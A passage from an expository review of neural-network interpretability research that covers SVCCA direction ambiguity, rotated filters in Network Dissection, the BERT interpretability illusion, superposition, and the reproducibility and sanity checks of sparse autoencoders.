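If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal, this correlation is the same at every angle. The mixtures at right angles to u and v also have this correlation, and are uncorrelated with the first pair. Every angle therefore gives a valid answer, and the data determine only the plane that contains the two directions. In the earlier example with neurons x and y in one network and x + y and x − y in the other, both correlations are 1, so SVCCA software could report x, x + y, or any direction between them as a shared direction.

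Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties cause a similar problem. Correlations of 0.990 and 0.989 measured on 1,000 images have sampling errors of about 0.0007 each, so repeating the analysis on new images could easily give mixtures of the two directions. When neurons outnumber images and every correlation is 1, the correlations give no reason to prefer one set of directions over another.

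This doesn't affect the finding that 25 shared directions preserve nearly all of a 512-neuron layer's accuracy. That experiment kept the whole 25-dimensional subspace, which is the same whichever directions one uses to describe it. But it would be a mistake to take the seventh SVCCA direction by itself and name it based on the images that activate it.

### Random directions and rotated filters

Bau and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Szegedy and colleagues that suggests the neuron axes are not special. The images that most strongly activated a random mixture of neurons seemed to have as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single neuron. If the axes were special, single neurons should be easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures.

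Bau and colleagues tested this on the fifth layer of an AlexNet they had trained to recognise scenes. They applied a random rotation, which replaces each of the 256 filters with a weighted sum of all of them, and counted how many different concepts had at least one detector. The number fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations lowered it by less.

The rotation didn't remove any information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, froze the lower layers of a similar network and retrained the top layers from new starting weights. Accuracy rose from 50.3 percent to 51.9 percent with the original activations and to 51.7 percent with rotated ones, so a network can work almost as well with far fewer recognisable detectors.

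The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few images with the highest values along a direction. Network Dissection scores a filter on the top 0.5 percent of all positions, which in this layer of AlexNet is about 50,000 positions across BRODEN. A direction can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the extended study, for example, one rotated direction seems to detect heads, judging by its top images, but overlaps poorly with the labelled heads in the dataset as a whole.

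Network Dissection uses the stricter measure, but its rotation experiment compares filters only with random directions, which are a weak baseline. Suppose the best direction for "dog" uses five filters equally. Its cosine with each of those filters is 0.45, while its cosine with a random direction in this layer is typically about 0.06. Single filters would then easily outperform random directions, even though no single filter represents "dog". The experiment shows that the filter axes are closer to the meaningful directions than random directions are, which is compatible with Net2Vec's finding that combinations usually do better than single filters.

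There is also good evidence that the detectors reflect what a network had to learn. In the extended study, a network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors. Networks trained to recognise scenes, which contain many kinds of objects, had the most detectors. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) builds on these results and argues that observing and manipulating single units can show how a network breaks a scene down into concepts.

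### One neuron and three meanings

Top examples can mislead even when they share an obvious pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections of text through the language model BERT and looked at the ten that most strongly activated each neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. The top sentences from a collection of novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

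To see how common this was, pairs of people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were the most activating or chosen at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
| --- | --- |
| Most activating for a neuron | 80% |
| Most activating for a random direction | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 14% |

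Random directions did as well as neurons, as in the 2013 study of images. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, so its pattern in one collection poorly predicted what it responded to in the others.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and resemble each other, even if the direction means nothing. People also see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators found far more than others. That neurons have no advantage is less surprising in this layer than it would be in AlexNet, because BERT doesn't apply a ReLU to the activations the researchers studied.

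The same paper found that some directions keep their meaning. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, the researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7 percent of neuron-word pairs. The trend appeared for between 23 and 30 percent of pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9 percent in all four. That last figure is far above chance, because only about one pair in 13 million would show a trend in four independent collections by luck. Many of the words with the most such trends were very common, such as "can", "is" and "that".

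These results limit what "global" can mean for a direction. A direction fitted to thousands of inputs is global compared with a heatmap, but those inputs may cover only a narrow range of what the network can process. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a direction that works only within such a range a dataset-level concept direction. The nearly perpendicular vectors that Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained for the same concept from two sets of photographs may be an example. The obvious remedy is to test a direction on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from several kinds of text for this reason, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that is most active in only one kind.

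### Choosing directions by a criterion

Researchers can also look for directions that do better than neurons, but the directions they find depend on the criteria they use. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a layer of 28 edge detectors that differed in three known ways: edge spacing, edge angle, and which side was dark. They then applied four standard methods to the layer's activations.

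Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, found all three properties. Principal component analysis, which requires perpendicular directions, missed the angle. Two other methods, including the non-negative factorization that Olah and colleagues used on single photographs, found none. In the first layer of GoogLeNet, with 16 directions each, independent component analysis found all seven properties the researchers expected, and principal component analysis found five. The researchers judged this by eye, knowing what they hoped to see, and they warn of confirmation bias. Still, different criteria gave different directions for the same activations.

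In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 with 256 directions from k-means clustering, which groups the activation vectors and uses each group's centre as a direction. They scored each neuron or direction by how alike its five most activating images were, using an automatic similarity measure that agreed moderately well with human judgements in early layers. The cluster directions scored higher than both the neurons and the directions from the other methods they tried.

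This result has a weakness related to Bolukbasi and colleagues' illusion. K-means groups images with similar activations, so the top images for a cluster's direction should resemble each other even if the direction means little away from that cluster. Klindt and colleagues partly address this with a harder test, where a program predicts which of two images activates a direction more. The cluster directions remained more predictable than the neurons when the images were less extreme.

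### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network has more features than neurons, an arrangement researchers call superposition. If so, no basis can include a direction for every feature.

Two neurons can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Measuring how far they lie along each of the three directions gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. When the first two features are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The positive readings still identify the features present, but at half their true strength. When all three are present, the activations cancel out to zero and the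 information is lost.

Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at a time. It would also explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the example, neuron 1 responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the others. A basis for this layer has two directions, so no basis could include the directions of all three features.

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that Klotz and colleagues tested, look for such directions without any concept labels. From a layer's activations a, they compute a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuild the activations from it:

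z = ReLU(E a + c)
â = D z + d

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants c and d to minimise

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

Each entry of z is a unit of the autoencoder, and the corresponding column of D is that unit's direction. The set of directions is called a dictionary. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. A common variant called TopK replaces the activity penalty with a rule that keeps only the k most active units for each input.

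The penalty breaks the symmetry. With the neuron axes as the dictionary, representing the activations (1, 0) takes one unit with a value of 1, so the penalty is λ. With axes turned by 45 degrees, it takes two units with values of 0.71, so the penalty is 1.41 λ. If features are sparse, the dictionary with the lowest penalty should be the one that gives each feature its own unit.

According to *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), researchers take a unit's direction from D rather than E because the rows of E detect a feature and so, like the weights of a classifier CAV, may also cancel out unrelated activity. After training, a person or a language model still has to name each unit by examining what activates it.

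### Training the dictionary twice

Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would list every feature in a model, which might let them verify claims such as "this model will never lie". This hope assumes that there is one list to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested that assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

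"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" paired the units of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once by comparing rows of the encoder matrix E and once by comparing columns of the decoder matrix D. A unit counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For autoencoders with about 33,000 units trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, 42 percent of units were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of each autoencoder's units, on average, appeared in none of the others.

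Units that appeared in only one run were harder to interpret on average, but many had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its cosine similarity to its closest available partner in the other run was 0.10. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would have missed this direction. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

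Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale and got a more favourable result. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 units each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, about 75 percent of the units in one autoencoder had a match in another, meaning a unit whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with theirs. These matches can't be luck, because the best match among 16,384 random directions in a layer with 768 neurons would have a cosine of only about 0.14. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

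Stability also varied widely between units, which the average doesn't show. About 52 percent of the units were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while 10 percent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 percent. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 percent. The type of autoencoder made a larger difference. In the table, explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduces. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each unit, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of k.

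| Type | Active units per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of autoencoder reproduces the activations least well. To avoid this tradeoff, Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the units that reappeared most often across many runs. After brief further training, it reproduced the activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK autoencoder and was more stable. But this method requires training several autoencoders first.

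### What the stable and unstable units do

The stable units are the best candidates so far for features that belong to the model itself. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of units and measured how well the autoencoder still reproduced the activations, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next word from the reproduced activations. Removing stable units did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. Each unstable unit was active less than half as often, but the larger group still accounted for more activity in total.

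Unstable units are also more likely to respond to substrings (fragments of words), and stable units to phrases. Substrings appeared in 38.9 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable units and 11.3 percent of those of stable units. Phrases appeared in 4.1 percent of the descriptions of unstable units and 32.0 percent of those of stable units.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable units fell sharply, though many units still received descriptions that fitted them well. So stability depends on what the model has learned, but a unit can receive a plausible description even when the model has learned nothing.

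The unstable units' directions covered much the same part of the activation space in different runs, even though the individual directions differed, so these units weren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run finds a different set of directions within a shared subspace, as SVCCA does when correlations are tied. They demonstrated this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had independent directions and another 20 lay in one plane. Units for the 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but units for the other 20 reappeared only about 25 percent of the time. When 20 directions share two dimensions, many different sets of units can rebuild the activations about equally well.

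It's less clear that this explains the unstable directions in GPT-2. The artificial plane takes up 2 of 32 dimensions, or 6 percent, while those directions effectively filled 59 to 65 percent of the layer's dimensions. Two subspaces that large would overlap a lot by chance. The researchers say crowding need not explain every unstable unit.

### Larger dictionaries and other models

The size of the dictionary also affects which features it contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) discusses a case from 2023 in which one unit responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger autoencoder had three units instead, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text.

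If the large dictionary contained the true features, its directions shouldn't break down further. To test this, the paper trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder could describe many of them as combinations of a few simpler directions, which resembled units from smaller autoencoders. Splitting therefore doesn't lead steadily towards the smallest parts, because a specific unit in a large dictionary may combine several general units from a small one. Paulo and Belrose also found that two runs agreed less as their dictionaries grew.

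Researchers who compare dictionaries from different models need to know how often two runs on the same model agree. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found matching features in language models with different architectures. Such matches support the idea that models share features, but mismatches are hard to interpret. If two runs on the same model share only 42 percent of their units, a similar figure for two different models would be no evidence that the models differ.

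Matches between features can also mislead when the autoencoders started from the same random seed. DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that this was true of every autoencoder in the company's Gemma Scope collection. An earlier study had used the collection to find matching features in adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to that result.

### Dictionaries with random directions

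Reproducibility alone doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, since two runs could also agree and both be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each autoencoder as many units as there were features.

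When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK found 43 percent of the features, while the other three types, including JumpReLU, found only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them the most common ones. On GPT-2, however, JumpReLU was more stable than TopK. The test was harsher than practice in one respect, because it had one active feature for every five dimensions, while the researchers' main comparison on a real model had about one active unit for every 14 dimensions.

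For that comparison, they used the language model Gemma-2-2B and restricted what the autoencoders could learn. In one version, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored close to fully trained autoencoders on how well automatic descriptions fitted the units (0.87 against 0.90), how well a single unit could predict a concept (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

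Even with the limit of 0.8, the restricted directions could learn a great deal. A direction that meets the limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with something perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions and trained only the rest of the autoencoder, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62 in another. Predicting a concept from a single unit still worked equally well in one setting, with a score of 0.70 whether or not the directions were frozen, but with 73,728 units to choose from, some will follow almost any concept by chance.

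Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the usual tests, not of sparse autoencoders. The criticism also makes Gerasimov and colleagues' stability test more valuable. Suppose two units start from random directions, unrelated to each other or to a given feature, and both move towards that feature as far as the limit of 0.8 allows. The cosine between them is then only 0.36, well below the 0.7 that counts as a match. Training must have moved the stable units in GPT-2 much farther than the limit allows.

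### Learned units and labelled concepts

People who already know which concept they want can fit a vector to labelled examples instead of searching a dictionary. *AxBench* compared the two approaches for steering language models and concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Similarly, Klotz and colleagues found that a linear classifier identified labelled attributes of birds better than groups of units did.

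Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the comparison was unfair because the names attached to the units were often poor. They used posts from the website Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", to rename units in autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-9b. For each tag, they looked for a unit that was active in a large share of the words in posts with that tag and in few other posts. They kept at most the 50 best unit-tag pairs for each forum, then steered the model by holding one unit at a high value.

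For several forums, steering with these units worked about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Prompting the model to include the topic still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that units chosen only for the text they respond to usually steered the model towards the same topic, so in those cases the model used what the unit encoded.

The new results don't settle which approach is better. *AxBench* chose one steering strength for all units, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best strength for each. They also kept only the units that best matched a tag, so concepts without a good unit dropped out of the comparison. Prompting improved with the new labels too, which suggests the topics were easier. The method also now needs labelled examples, as TCAV and Net2Vec do, so it loses the main advantage sparse autoencoders had over them.
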